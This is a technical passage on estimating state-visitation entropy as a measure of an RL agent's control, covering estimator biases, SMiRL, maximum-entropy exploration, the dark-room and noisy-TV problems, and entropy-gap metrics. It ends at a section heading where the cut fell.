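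## Computing the entropy of visited states

State-visitation entropy measures how widely the state of the environment varied while the agent acted. A researcher can compute it without choosing an event to count, and it covers every object the researcher tracks, whether or not the agent was looking at it. Rhinehart and colleagues report it for TwoRoom and OneRoomCapture3D.

### The formula

Number the steps of an episode from 0 to T − 1, and call the state at step t sₜ. The state-visitation distribution gives each state s its average probability over those steps:

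$$d(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Pr(s_t = s)$$

In a recording of a single episode, each of these probabilities is 1 or 0, because the environment either was in state s at that step or wasn't. So d(s) is just the share of steps spent in s. The entropy of the distribution is

$$H(d) = -\sum_{s} d(s)\ln d(s)$$

and states that never occur add nothing to the sum. The entropy is zero if the environment stays in one state throughout. It reaches its maximum, ln K, if the environment divides its time evenly among K states. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Raising e to the power H gives a number that is easier to picture: how many equally common states would produce the same entropy.

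The formula ignores the order of the visits. A particle that circles through eight cells in a fixed order has the same entropy as one that jumps among them uniformly at random. A low value therefore means that the visits were concentrated in a few states, not that the motion was predictable.

### One particle in eight cells

If a particle spends an eighth of a 100-step episode in each of 8 cells, the entropy of its visited states is ln 8 ≈ 2.08 nats.

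Now suppose the agent tags the particle at step 20. By then the particle has spent 2.5 steps in each cell, and it spends the other 80 steps wherever it stopped. That cell ends up with 82.5 of the 100 steps, and the other seven have 2.5 each:

$$H = -0.825\ln 0.825 - 7\times 0.025\ln 0.025 \approx 0.80$$

If the agent doesn't tag the particle until step 60, the last cell has a share of 0.475 and each of the others has 0.075, so the entropy is about 1.71 nats. The entropy is equivalent to that of 8 equally common cells in the episode without a tag, 5.5 in the one with the late tag and 2.2 in the one with the early tag.

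The final lock count is one particle out of one for both tags, but the entropy depends on when the agent gained control. So does the lock fraction averaged over all steps, which is 80% for the early tag and 40% for the late one. The entropy doesn't fall linearly with the time the particle is locked, though. The late tag keeps the particle still for 40% of the episode but lowers the entropy by only 0.37 nats, or 18%.

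Entropy also reflects partial control, which a lock count misses however it is averaged. Suppose the agent traps the particle at step 20 without tagging it, and the particle bounces between two cells until the end. The lock count is zero, but the entropy is 1.28 nats, between the values for the early tag and the late one.

All of this assumes that every step has equal weight. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, distinguish this average from two others in common use. A discounted average gives each step γ times the weight of the step before, for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.9 and no end to the episode, the first 20 steps have 88% of the weight, and the early tag lowers the entropy only to 2.04 nats. The third version uses the long-run distribution, which describes where the environment settles if the episode never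 ends. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026), for instance, computes that distribution and its entropy from the eigenvectors of a matrix, without running the policy being judged. But a tagged particle never moves again, so in any one run its long-run entropy is zero whether the agent tagged it at step 20 or step 60. The equal-weight average over the episode is the right one for judging when an agent gained control.

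### What to include in the state

The formula does not specify what counts as a "state", and this choice can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Rhinehart and colleagues include only the positions of the dynamic objects (the particles or the box) and leave out the agent.

To see why, suppose the agent tags the particle at step 20 and patrols 8 cells of its own throughout the episode, evenly and independently of the particle. The joint entropy of their positions is 0.80 nats for the particle plus 2.08 for the agent, or 2.88. If a second agent stands still and never tags the particle, the joint entropy is 2.08 nats for the particle plus 0 for the agent, or 2.08. When the state includes the agent, the second agent therefore appears to have the more orderly environment, even though it did nothing.

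Computing entropy over the simulator's full state would be worse, because that state often includes a clock. No state then recurs, so every agent gets the same entropy, ln 100 = 4.61 nats for a 100-step episode. Ammunition that only runs down has a similar but weaker effect, because the agent can't return to an earlier state after firing a shot.

Other researchers use broader states. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) represents simple grid games as a map with one layer for each type of object and a 1 wherever such an object stands. In one environment, a maze, only the agent moves, so the entropy depends entirely on the agent's movements. An agent trained there to keep surprise low learned to stand in place. In another environment, the agent chases butterflies, so the entropy depends on both the butterflies'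 movements and the agent's.

Matusch and colleagues go further and use the whole screen image. They convert each image to greyscale, shrink it to 8 by 8 pixels and sort each pixel into one of four brightness levels. In their examples, the positions of the player, the ball or a fish are still visible after this processing. Anything else that changes the picture can also remain visible. In Minecraft, for example, an agent turning on the spot sees many different images of an unchanged landscape. The method therefore measures the entropy of observations, which differs from the entropy of the world's true state.

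The thresholds between brightness levels come from the images of all the agents together, so adding an agent could shift the thresholds and change the scores of the agents already in the comparison.

### How fine a grid

Even when the state is only a position, counting visits requires a grid. The table gives the entropy, in nats, of the one-particle example on different grids. In the last row, the cells are so small that the moving particle never enters the same one twice.

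| Cells | Never tagged | Tagged at step 60 | Tagged at step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 1.71 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 2.21 | 0.99 |
| No cell revisited | 4.61 | 3.08 | 1.05 |

Doubling the number of cells adds 0.69 nats for a particle that is always moving but only about 0.19 for one that stops at step 20. A finer grid therefore widens the gap between the agents, and neither subtracting a constant nor dividing by the maximum undoes this. For example, the early tag scores 39% of the maximum on 8 cells, 36% on 16 and 23% in the last row.

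The ranking stays the same in this example, but another choice of grid could change it. On a grid of two big cells, a particle that drifts around one half of the room has an entropy of zero, like a frozen one. In TwoRoom the grid is part of the game, so no cell size has to be chosen, but this also means that entropies from the normal and large versions are not on the same scale.

### Counting visits

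In TwoRoom, Rhinehart and colleagues estimate d(s) by counting how often each state occurs. These counts are exact as a description of the 100 steps that happened. But if a researcher uses them to estimate how the particles tend to behave under a policy, the entropy computed from them is too low on average.

Entropy computed from visit counts is too low on average. After a single step it is zero, whatever the particle is doing, and more steps shrink the error without removing it. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) includes a short proof. The observed frequency of each state is correct on average, but the entropy formula applies −x ln x to it. This curve bends downwards, so random variation in the frequencies lowers the average result (Jensen's inequality). For K states and N independent samples, the shortfall is about (K − 1)/(2N).

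The Miller–Madow correction adds this amount back, using the number of distinct states observed in place of K. For one particle on 8 cells and 100 steps, it adds 7/200 = 0.035 nats, almost exactly the missing amount. Two particles that can share a cell have 64 joint arrangements, and three have 512. The next table shows the average results when each particle's position is drawn independently and uniformly at every step.

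| Particles | Arrangements | True entropy | Counting | With Miller–Madow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.08 | 2.04 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 64 | 4.16 | 3.79 | 4.04 |
| 3 | 512 | 6.24 | 4.48 | 4.93 |

With two particles, only about 51 of the 64 arrangements appear, so the correction is 50/200 = 0.25 nats, less than the shortfall of 0.37 nats. With three particles, the correction hardly helps. An entropy estimate from counts cannot exceed ln N, which is 4.61 nats here, because 100 steps can show at most 100 different arrangements.

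A high ratio of occupied cells to samples is a sign that the entropy estimate may be unreliable. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) uses this ratio for a related quantity, the information that regions of a neural network's input space carry about the correct label. Its estimates became uninformative at ratios of 0.74 and 0.95, where most samples had a region to themselves. In the particle example, the ratio is 0.08 for one particle, about 0.51 for two and 0.91 for three.

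In the large TwoRoom, five particles move in a room of roughly 100 cells. Recording counts could mean counting each particle's cells separately or counting joint arrangements, and the two give very different numbers. There are about 10 billion joint arrangements. If all five particles wander evenly, their true joint entropy is about 23 nats, and it drops to 4.6 if four of them are locked from the start. Estimated from a joint count over 100 steps, the entropy would fall only from 4.6 to about 4.0, so an agent that had locked four of the five particles would look barely better than one that had locked none.

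Counting each particle separately and adding up the results avoids most of this, but the sum doesn't account for any coordination between particles. If two particles always moved together, their joint entropy would be that of one particle, while the sum would be twice that.

### Steps that depend on each other

The Miller–Madow correction assumes independent samples, and successive positions of a moving object are anything but independent. De Gregorio, Sánchez and Toral (2023), in *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences*, study sequences in which each state depends on the one before. For these, the shortfall has an additional term:

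$$\text{shortfall} \approx \frac{K-1}{2N} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=2}^{K}\frac{\lambda_i}{1-\lambda_i}$$

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues, other than 1, of the matrix of transition probabilities between states. When an eigenvalue is close to 1, earlier states affect later ones for a long time, which makes the term large.

Suppose a particle in a row of 8 cells steps left or right at random, and stays put for a step if it runs into the end wall. The sum of the eigenvalue terms is 14, so over 100 steps the shortfall is 0.035 + 0.14 = 0.175 nats. This is five times the Miller–Madow correction of 0.035, because the particle doesn't have time to visit the cells evenly.

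A particle that sweeps steadily from wall to wall, by contrast, covers the cells almost evenly, so counting alone gives 2.08 nats. The Miller–Madow correction would raise this to 2.11, which is above the maximum for 8 cells. De Gregorio and colleagues' own correction also fails for regular cycles like this one, because some of the eigenvalues then have size 1, and they recommend omitting it for such cycles.

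A comparison of ten estimators included sequences with 64 possible states and at most a few dozen samples. Counting and Miller–Madow had the largest biases but varied the least from one sequence to the next, while some of the least biased estimators varied a lot. The best compromise between bias and variability was the Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek estimator, which starts from a prior designed to treat all values of the entropy as about equally likely. It requires the number of possible states, which is easy to determine in a grid world but much harder for images.

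The Chao–Shen estimator doesn't need that number. It uses the number of states seen exactly once to estimate the total probability of the unseen states. With two particles on 8 cells, about 21 of the 100 steps fall in arrangements visited only once, so the estimate is about 21%. This is close to the true value of about 20%, since 13 of the 64 arrangements are unseen.

No entropy estimator is unbiased for every distribution. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) explains that counting is reliable only with many more samples than states. If the number of samples grows only in proportion to the number of states, the worst-case error never disappears, with or without Miller–Madow. The best methods are about as accurate with n samples as counting is with n ln n, so they would get from 100 steps what counting gets from about 460. That would help a lot with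 two particles but little with five. Neuroscientists face the same problem with patterns of nerve impulses, and *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) proposes another estimator for such cases, which performs about as well as some of the best existing ones.

### Fitting a Gaussian

The box in OneRoomCapture3D has a continuous position, so there are no cells to count. Rhinehart and colleagues fit a diagonal Gaussian to it, a bell curve with its own spread along each axis and no correlation between axes. The entropy of a continuous variable is called differential entropy, and for this distribution it is

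$$h = \sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e\,\sigma_j^2) = \sum_j (1.42 + \ln\sigma_j)$$

where σⱼ is the standard deviation along axis j. The method needs only a mean and a variance per axis, which 150 steps are enough to estimate roughly.

Unlike the entropy of a count, differential entropy depends on the units of measurement and can be negative. If the box's position on the floor has a standard deviation of 2 metres along both axes, its entropy is 4.22 nats. In centimetres, the same positions have an entropy of 13.43 nats, because each axis adds ln 100. If the standard deviation is 10 centimetres, the entropy in metres is −1.77 nats. Zero therefore has no special meaning, and it makes sense to subtract one differential entropy from another in the same units, but not to say that one is 30% lower. A box that is frozen for the entire episode has a standard deviation of zero and an entropy of minus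 infinity. A programmer can prevent this by setting a minimum spread, but then the agent's best possible score depends on that setting.

A more serious weakness is that the Gaussian entropy depends only on how far the box strays from its average position. Suppose a box moves evenly along a 10-metre axis for the whole episode. The Gaussian entropy along that axis is 2.48 nats (the exact figure is ln 10 = 2.30). If the agent instead freezes the box against the end wall after 60% of the episode, entropy computed from counts on a grid would fall, but the Gaussian entropy rises to 2.62 because all the steps at the wall are far from the middle.

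Freezing the box after 20% of the episode lowers the Gaussian entropy to 2.29 nats if the box stops at the wall and to 1.67 if it stops in the centre. The wall case is plausible, since an agent in OneRoomCapture3D can capture the box by pinning it against a wall. I would trust this version of the metric to separate a box captured early from one never captured, but not to rank agents whose scores are close.

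### Multiplying simple distributions

Hugessen and colleagues avoid joint arrangements by treating every cell on each layer of their map as a separate yes-or-no (Bernoulli) variable. If a cell is occupied for a share p of the steps, its entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and the map's entropy is the sum over all cells and layers. Adding objects doesn't add cells, so the number of quantities to estimate stays manageable.

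The model treats the cells as independent, even though a particle in one cell can't be in another. For the free particle in 8 cells, each with p = 1/8, the cell entropies sum to 3.01 nats, but the true entropy is 2.08. The late tag gives 2.56 and the early one 1.28. These values are in the right order but all too high. For a single object moving evenly over a large map, the excess approaches one nat.

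This method also can't detect relationships between objects, for the same reason that adding up separate particle counts can't. Because a layer shows only the type of object, the map doesn't change when two butterflies swap places.

For images from the Atari game *Freeway*, where pixels aren't simply on or off, Hugessen and colleagues fit a separate Gaussian to each pixel. This brings back the problems of differential entropy for every pixel. Background pixels that never change have zero variance, so any minimum the programmer sets for the variance enters the total once for each of them.

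### Measuring distances to neighbours

Nearest-neighbour estimators need neither a grid nor an assumed shape. They start from the observation that samples lie close together where a distribution is dense. Suppose a researcher has 100 recorded positions along a 10-metre track, and the third-nearest neighbour of one of them is 0.15 metres away. Three neighbours then lie within a stretch of 0.3 metres, so the density there is about 3/(100 × 0.3) = 0.1 per metre, which is correct for an object that moves evenly along the track. Averaging the negative logarithm of such densities gives the entropy. *CIM* (2022), which trains simulated robots with intrinsic rewards, uses the form

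$$\hat{h} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\!\left(\frac{N V_i}{k}\right) + \ln k - \psi(k)$$

where Vᵢ is the volume of the ball around sample i that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour. The last two terms correct a known bias, and ψ is a standard function called the digamma function. The correction is 0.58 nats for k = 1 and 0.18 for k = 3.

Frozen objects are a problem here too, because if a box spends 80 steps in exactly the same place, the distances between those samples are zero and their logarithms are minus infinity. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Value-Conditional State Entropy Exploration* (2023) avoids this in its reward by adding 1 to the distance before taking the logarithm and dropping the constant terms. This works well enough as a signal to the agent of which states are unusual, but the average is no longer an entropy in nats and shouldn't be listed as one in a table.

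The estimator also assumes independent samples. If the box moves slowly, the nearest neighbours of each position are often just the box's positions a moment earlier and later. The estimator then overestimates the density and underestimates the entropy. Taking positions far apart in time, or from separate episodes, reduces the problem but leaves fewer samples or changes which entropy is being estimated.

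The number of dimensions is a harder limit. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, note that the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/D), where n is the number of sampled episodes and D is the number of dimensions. For the position of one box on a floor, D is 2, so halving the error takes four times as many episodes. For five boxes, D is 10, so it takes 1,024 times as many. Ashlag and colleagues reduce D by measuring only some features of the state, which is another reason to track only the moving objects.

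When states are images, the researcher must choose how to measure the distance between them. *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (2021) applies the method to high-dimensional observations using a randomly initialised encoder, a network that turns each image into a shorter list of numbers. Two images that are close under one encoder may be far apart under another, so entropies are comparable only if the researcher uses the same encoder for every agent.

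### One episode or many

Read literally, the formula for d(s) describes visits pooled over many episodes, because its probabilities cover everything that might happen under the policy. Rhinehart and colleagues instead estimate the distribution during one episode and report its entropy at the last step, when the estimate is based on the most data. This entropy can be very different from that of the pooled distribution.

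Suppose an agent tags the particle at step 20 of every episode, but in a different, random cell each time. The entropy within each episode is 0.80 nats. Pooled over many episodes, the particle has spent equal time in all 8 cells, so the entropy is 2.08 nats, the same as if the agent had never tagged it. Now suppose another agent always waits until the particle is in the same corner and tags it there at step 20. Its within-episode and pooled entropies are both about 0.80 nats. The pooled entropy minus the average within-episode entropy measures how much the episodes differed from each other. This difference is 1.28 nats for the first agent and close to zero for the second.

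Mutti and colleagues point out that the average within-episode entropy cannot exceed the pooled entropy, again by Jensen's inequality. Their example is an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough steps to visit every state once. An agent with a memory can explore one room and then the other, but the best an agent without one can do is choose a room with equal probability each time it is in the middle. Its visits are then even when pooled over many episodes, but it explores the same room twice in half of them, so its average within-episode entropy is about 0.35 nats below the pooled entropy.

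An agent trained to raise the pooled entropy may hardly move. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a three-state environment in which every policy that maximises a discounted version of this entropy picks a state at random and stays there. By contrast, Ashlag and colleagues describe an agent in a small grid with a goal that is rewarded for the entropy of one episode at a time. It tends to follow the same long, winding route every time, because that route visits the most states. To get varied routes, they needed to include several episodes in each entropy estimate.

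Pooling states across episodes hides how much control an agent has within each episode. Pooling 150 episodes of 100 steps gives 15,000 samples, which reduces the Miller–Madow correction for two particles on 8 cells from about 0.3 nats to 0.002. But this makes the estimate precise only for the pooled distribution, where the agent that freezes the particle in random places still scores 2.08 nats per particle. Averaging the 150 within-episode entropies instead gives a steadier estimate, but it remains too low because each of those entropies is too low.

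Matusch and colleagues pool the images from an agent's entire lifetime, up to 100 million in each Atari game. For a learning agent, this mixes unskilled early episodes with later ones, so the entropy doesn't describe any single policy. If an agent learned halfway through to keep everything on screen still, the varied images from the first half would still count toward its entropy.

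## Whether control lowers or raises entropy, and the comparison with a random agent

Researchers who use entropy to measure control have to decide whether lower or higher entropy counts as more control. An agent that freezes a particle lowers the entropy of its environment, and an agent that carries a cube to every corner of a room raises it. Some training methods are based on lowering entropy and others on raising it, and each approach has a well-known way of failing.

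### Low entropy as order kept against disturbance

Some environments become disorderly by themselves. In *Tetris*, pieces keep falling and fill the board unless a skilled player clears them. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) calls such environments unstable and argues that much of the real world is like this. People build houses and cities, for example, to keep out cold, wind and storms. An agent in an unstable environment can keep entropy low only by repeatedly acting well, so it is unlikely to do so by accident.

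SMiRL stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent's reward is

$$r(s_t) = \log p_{t-1}(s_t)$$

where p is a simple model of the states seen so far in the episode. The reward is the negative of the surprise, so familiar states earn more. Suppose one square of the *Tetris* board has been full for 10% of the steps so far. If it is empty at the next step, it contributes ln 0.9 = −0.11 to the reward, and if it is full, it contributes ln 0.1 = −2.30. The model treats the squares as independent, so the total is the sum over all 40 squares of the small board that Berseth and colleagues used. A nearly empty board looks much the same from one step to the next, but the agent has to clear rows to keep it that way.

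The expected surprise is never less than the entropy of the states, and the two are equal if the model is accurate. Raising the reward therefore lowers an upper bound on the entropy. Because the model changes after every step, the same state can earn different rewards at different times. So the agent receives the model's parameters and the step number along with the state, which lets it learn to accept some surprise early to reduce surprise later.

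A low entropy would only show that this training worked, so evidence of control has to come from outcomes. In *Tetris*, the agent stopped dying after 3,000 training epochs, matching an oracle trained to avoid death. RND, which seeks novelty, and ICM, a curiosity method that rewards prediction errors, made increasingly varied patterns of blocks and played worse over time. In the ViZDoom scenarios TakeCover and DefendTheLine, the SMiRL agent learned to dodge the monsters' fireballs. A simulated humanoid robot braced itself at the edge of a cliff, kept its place on a pedestal despite random forces and flying boxes, and jumped forward on a treadmill carrying it backward. It fell less often in all three tasks.

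*Tetris* is the best evidence here of control over the surroundings, because the agent decides where the blocks go and which disappear. A robot that stays upright mostly controls its own body, and an agent that dodges a fireball doesn't prevent more from coming.

### High entropy as reach

Low entropy can also result from a lack of control. Someone who spends all day in one room may have chosen to stay there or may be unable to open the door, and the entropy of their position is zero in both cases. An agent that spends equal time in every state has at least shown that it can reach them all.

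Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, train agents to do this. Their method builds up a collection of policies in rounds:

1. Estimate how often the current collection visits each state.
2. Give each state a reward equal to the slope of the entropy with respect to its share of visits, which is −ln d(s) − 1.
3. Train a new policy on these rewards and add it to the collection with a small weight.

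A state with 1% of the visits has a reward of 3.6 in the next round, while one with 50% has a reward of −0.3, so each new policy tends to visit states that earlier policies rarely reached. Hazan and colleagues prove that the collection's entropy gets as close to the maximum as desired if the estimates and the training are accurate enough. The number of rounds their guarantee requires grows with the number of states.

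The method was tested on a car in a valley, a pendulum and a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, against a baseline agent that chose random actions. Entropy rose over training in all three. As the collection grew, Ant also reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time.

These experiments provide little evidence about control over anything beyond the car, the pendulum or the robot, because the states describe nothing else. Also, the wide coverage comes from the whole collection of policies. A single episode could cover very little, because the agent draws one policy from the collection at the start and follows it to the end.

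The two ideas conflict less than they seem to, because SMiRL lowers entropy within an episode, while Hazan and colleagues raise it across many episodes. An agent that always froze a particle quickly, but in a different cell each time, would do fairly well by both standards. Berseth and colleagues also found that seeking novelty can help an agent find better ways to avoid surprise. Adding a novelty reward improved the robot's gait on the treadmill. In HauntedHouse, a maze where enemies chase the agent, SMiRL explored enough to reach a safe room only when it was also rewarded for visiting new locations.

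### The dark room

The simplest way to minimise surprise is to find a place where nothing happens and stay there. This is the dark-room problem, and the empty room in TwoRoom is named after it. It was first raised as an objection to the free-energy principle, a neuroscience theory that organisms act to minimise their long-term surprise. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the book of that name, quotes a version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who grants that staying in a dark room would smooth things out but objects that "There's more to life than that."

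Defenders of the theory reply that surprise depends on what an organism expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the entropy of the states, H[S], from their entropy given a model, H[S|m]. The model includes expectations from evolution or experience, such as an aversion to dehydration. A person locked in a dark room would be very surprised to be there, even though what they see is predictable. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might not be surprised to be in the same room.

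This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't help with the metric. State-visitation entropy, H[S], includes no built-in expectations, so the dark room gets a perfect score. SMiRL's model starts afresh in each episode and soon adapts to whatever the agent sees, so it has the same problem. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, point out that the defenders' reply does not apply to a reward without preferences.

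A researcher can supply the expectations by hand. Berseth and colleagues filled the model with pictures of a desired *Tetris* board, such as a box or a checkerboard pattern, and the agent arranged its blocks to imitate them. However, choosing a desired board gives the agent a task again.

Unstable environments make dark rooms harder to find but don't eliminate them. In ViZDoom, SMiRL agents learned to end the episode as soon as possible, which returned them to a familiar starting position, so Berseth and colleagues had to make the player invulnerable during training. In *Tetris*, an agent could keep the entropy low by quickly stacking pieces into one tower and losing, so the researchers let the episode continue after a loss, with a cleared board and the same record of past states. These changes partly explain the skilled play, since they closed off easier ways of avoiding surprise.

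### The noisy television

The opposite failure happens when an agent that seeks novelty finds a source of endless random change. The usual example is a television showing static or switching channels at random. Burda and colleagues explain that this traps an agent rewarded for prediction errors because even a perfect model of the environment can't predict a random event. The agent's expected reward is then the entropy of that event. They put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. This drastically slowed its progress towards a goal, although some agents learned to reach it consistently after much longer training.

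State-visitation entropy has the same weakness if the state includes the screen. An agent that patrols 8 cells evenly has an entropy of 2.08 nats. If it sits still and flicks through 30 channels at random, its entropy is higher, at ln 30 = 3.40 nats, even though it doesn't choose which channel each change produces.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty that more experience can reduce from randomness that more data can't remove. It also distinguishes a television that is already on from one the agent switches on with a remote control. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes a method that ignores anything the agent can't affect, including an ordinary television. The method becomes vulnerable again when the agent has a remote control, because the agent can then affect the picture.

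The trap can be the agent's best available option rather than a mistake that more training would fix. In a small example from *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), watching television moves the agent at random between two states. When the curiosity reward had enough weight, the agent reliably learned to watch television instead of collecting the task reward elsewhere. Viteri and colleagues prove a similar result for a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or play with a display of random digits and colours. Every policy that maximises a reward for surprising observations skips the inspection. So does every policy that maximises a reward for rare observations, if the agent has at least 64 steps.

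A noisy television can also mislead a researcher who uses coverage as a metric. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares an RND agent with SGCRL, a method that trains an agent to reach a goal. With a noisy television in one room, the environment had 371 states, counting those that differed only in the noise. RND covered 91% of them and SGCRL 36%. But RND spent roughly two to four times as long in the television room as SGCRL did, and the noise lowered its success rate by about 11%, compared with 8% for SGCRL.

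Leaving the television out of the state prevents this. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a 30-by-30 grid in which half of the cells show random pixels, but the agent's movements are fully predictable. It tests one version of RND that sees the agent's position and another that sees the pixels. The noise would not affect an entropy computed from positions, but an entropy computed from pixels would rise whenever the agent entered the noisy half. To make this choice, a researcher must know in advance which parts of the environment are noise.

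### SMiRL's relative entropy gap

If low entropy shows control in some environments and high entropy in others, it would help to know which kind an environment is. Berseth and colleagues propose a test using three agents. They measure the entropy reached by SMiRL, by RND and by a random agent, and compute

$$G = (H_{\text{RND}} - H_{\text{random}}) + (H_{\text{SMiRL}} - H_{\text{random}})$$

This difference, G, is called the relative entropy gap. In an unstable environment, random actions already produce a lot of entropy, so RND should add little while SMiRL removes a lot, making G negative. In a stable environment, a random agent stays close to where it started, so RND can add a lot of entropy while SMiRL can remove little, and G should be positive.

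| Environment | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| DefendTheLine | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| *Tetris* | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| TakeCover | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| *Carnival* | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| *River Raid* | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| *Gravitar* | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| *Berzerk* | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

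(The raw entropies in Berseth and colleagues' appendix imply +1.2 for RND in TakeCover, which would make that gap −6.1. The appendix also lists the first three gaps against the wrong environments.)

The gap compares how much RND raised the entropy with how much SMiRL lowered it, so it doesn't measure how much control an agent has. In *Gravitar*, SMiRL lowered the entropy by 26.5, more than twice as much as in *Tetris*, but the gap is positive because RND raised the entropy even more. A gap near zero could mean that neither agent can change the entropy or that both can change it a great deal. The gap also depends on how well the two agents learned. In *River Raid*, the agent trained to lower the entropy ended up with higher entropy than the random agent.

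The sizes of the gaps also can't be compared across environments, because the models treat state variables as independent and add up their entropies. Suppose we redraw the *Tetris* board so that each square takes up 2 by 2 pixels and use every pixel as a variable. If the agents play exactly as before, each square counts four times and the gap goes from −10.4 to −41.6, which would make *Tetris* look about as unstable as DefendTheLine.

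The entropy gaps in these two environments are also hard to compare. *Tetris* squares are either full or empty, so the entropy can't fall below zero, and SMiRL could have lowered it by at most the random agent's 17.1. Berseth and colleagues model the ViZDoom images with Gaussians, whose entropy has no lower bound. In DefendTheLine, the entropy was 19.9 for the random agent and −23.4 for SMiRL. The sign of the gap between the two agents is therefore more informative than its size.

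### Dropping the sign

Hugessen and colleagues avoid choosing a direction by measuring how far an agent's entropy is from a random agent's, whether above or below:

$$f = \frac{|H_{\text{agent}} - H_{\text{random}}|}{|H_{\text{random}}|}$$

They reason that a random agent can't control the entropy because its actions don't respond to what happens, so an agent whose entropy is very different from the random agent's must be exerting control.

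Hugessen and colleagues use f to train what they call a surprise-adaptive agent. Before each episode, a simple learning rule chooses whether to reward the agent for low or high surprise. After the episode, the rule receives f as feedback, so it comes to favour whichever reward takes the agent further from random behaviour. They compare this agent with one that always minimises surprise, one that always maximises it, one trained on the task reward and a random one.

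In the maze, where only the agent moves, maximising surprise raised the entropy a lot, while minimising it lowered the entropy only a little. The adaptive agent learned to maximise surprise, and it and the surprise-maximising agent were the only ones that consistently found the goal. In *Tetris*, the adaptive agent learned to minimise surprise and survived as well as the agent trained on the task.

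The results in Butterflies, where the agent catches randomly moving butterflies, depended on the size of the map. On the large map (32 by 32 cells), a random agent catches few butterflies, so the entropy stays high. The adaptive agent learned to minimise surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies. On the small map (10 by 10 cells), minimising and maximising surprise changed the entropy by about the same amount, and the adaptive agent learned to maximise it by avoiding butterflies. Hugessen and colleagues conclude that the adaptive agent earns high task rewards in all of these simple environments, but this is hard to reconcile with its behaviour on the small map, where it avoided the butterflies it was supposed to catch.

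They also varied the number of butterflies on the large map. The adaptive agent avoided butterflies when there were many, caught almost all of them when there were very few, and switched between the two when the number was in between. Catching a butterfly takes the same skill in every case, so the main change was in how the random agent did.

The formula may be part of the explanation. When states are discrete, entropy can't fall below zero, so an agent that lowers it can score at most f = 1. The maximum score for raising entropy depends on the random agent. With 64 possible states, the maximum entropy is 4.16 nats, which an agent reaches by visiting all states equally often. This gives f = 1.77 if the random agent's entropy is 1.5 nats, but only 0.39 if it is 3 nats. Raising entropy can earn the higher score only if the random agent's entropy is below half the maximum.

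Hugessen and colleagues also tested agents on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games that they had not chosen for their entropy. The adaptive agent matched the task-trained agent in *Freeway* and came close in *Breakout*. In *Seaquest*, *Space Invaders* and *Asterix*, the task-trained agent and the random agent had similar entropies, so a skilled player of these games would have an f close to zero, like a random agent. Although a large f shows that an agent behaves differently from a random one, an agent with a small f may still have control.

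### What the ratio fixes and what it doesn't

Dividing by the random agent's entropy corrects for the way SMiRL's gap grows with the number of pixels. If we redraw *Tetris* with four pixels per square, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow fourfold, so f stays the same. From the entropies that Berseth and colleagues published, SMiRL's f is 0.70 in *Tetris* and 0.31 in *Assault*, although the gap is larger in *Assault*.

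Adding things the agent can't affect still changes f. In the example of the particle that moves among 8 cells, a random agent that happens to tag the particle at step 60 has an entropy of 1.71 nats. An agent that tags it at step 20 has an entropy of 0.80 nats, so f = 0.53. Three lights flickering on and off at random in the room would add 2.08 nats to both entropies. This would lower f to 0.24, although the agent handled the particle just as well.

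For continuous states, f also depends on the units, as differential entropy does. If the random agent has a differential entropy of 2 nats and the trained agent has 1, then f = 1/2 = 0.5. Measuring the same positions in a smaller unit that adds 2 nats to each entropy gives 4 and 3, so f = 1/4 = 0.25. A larger unit that subtracts 2 nats from each would make the random agent's entropy zero and f infinite.

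In the Gaussian pixel model that Hugessen and colleagues use for the full Atari version of *Freeway*, recording brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 adds ln 255 = 5.54 nats per pixel, or 5,540 nats for 1,000 pixels, and makes almost any f tiny. This affects the adaptive agent's choice of direction much less, because both directions are divided by the same number. But comparing f between *Freeway* and *Tetris* would be meaningless. SMiRL's published entropies for DefendTheLine show the same problem. They give an f of about 2.2, which would mean that the agent removed more than twice the entropy there was.

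### Does a random agent have no control?

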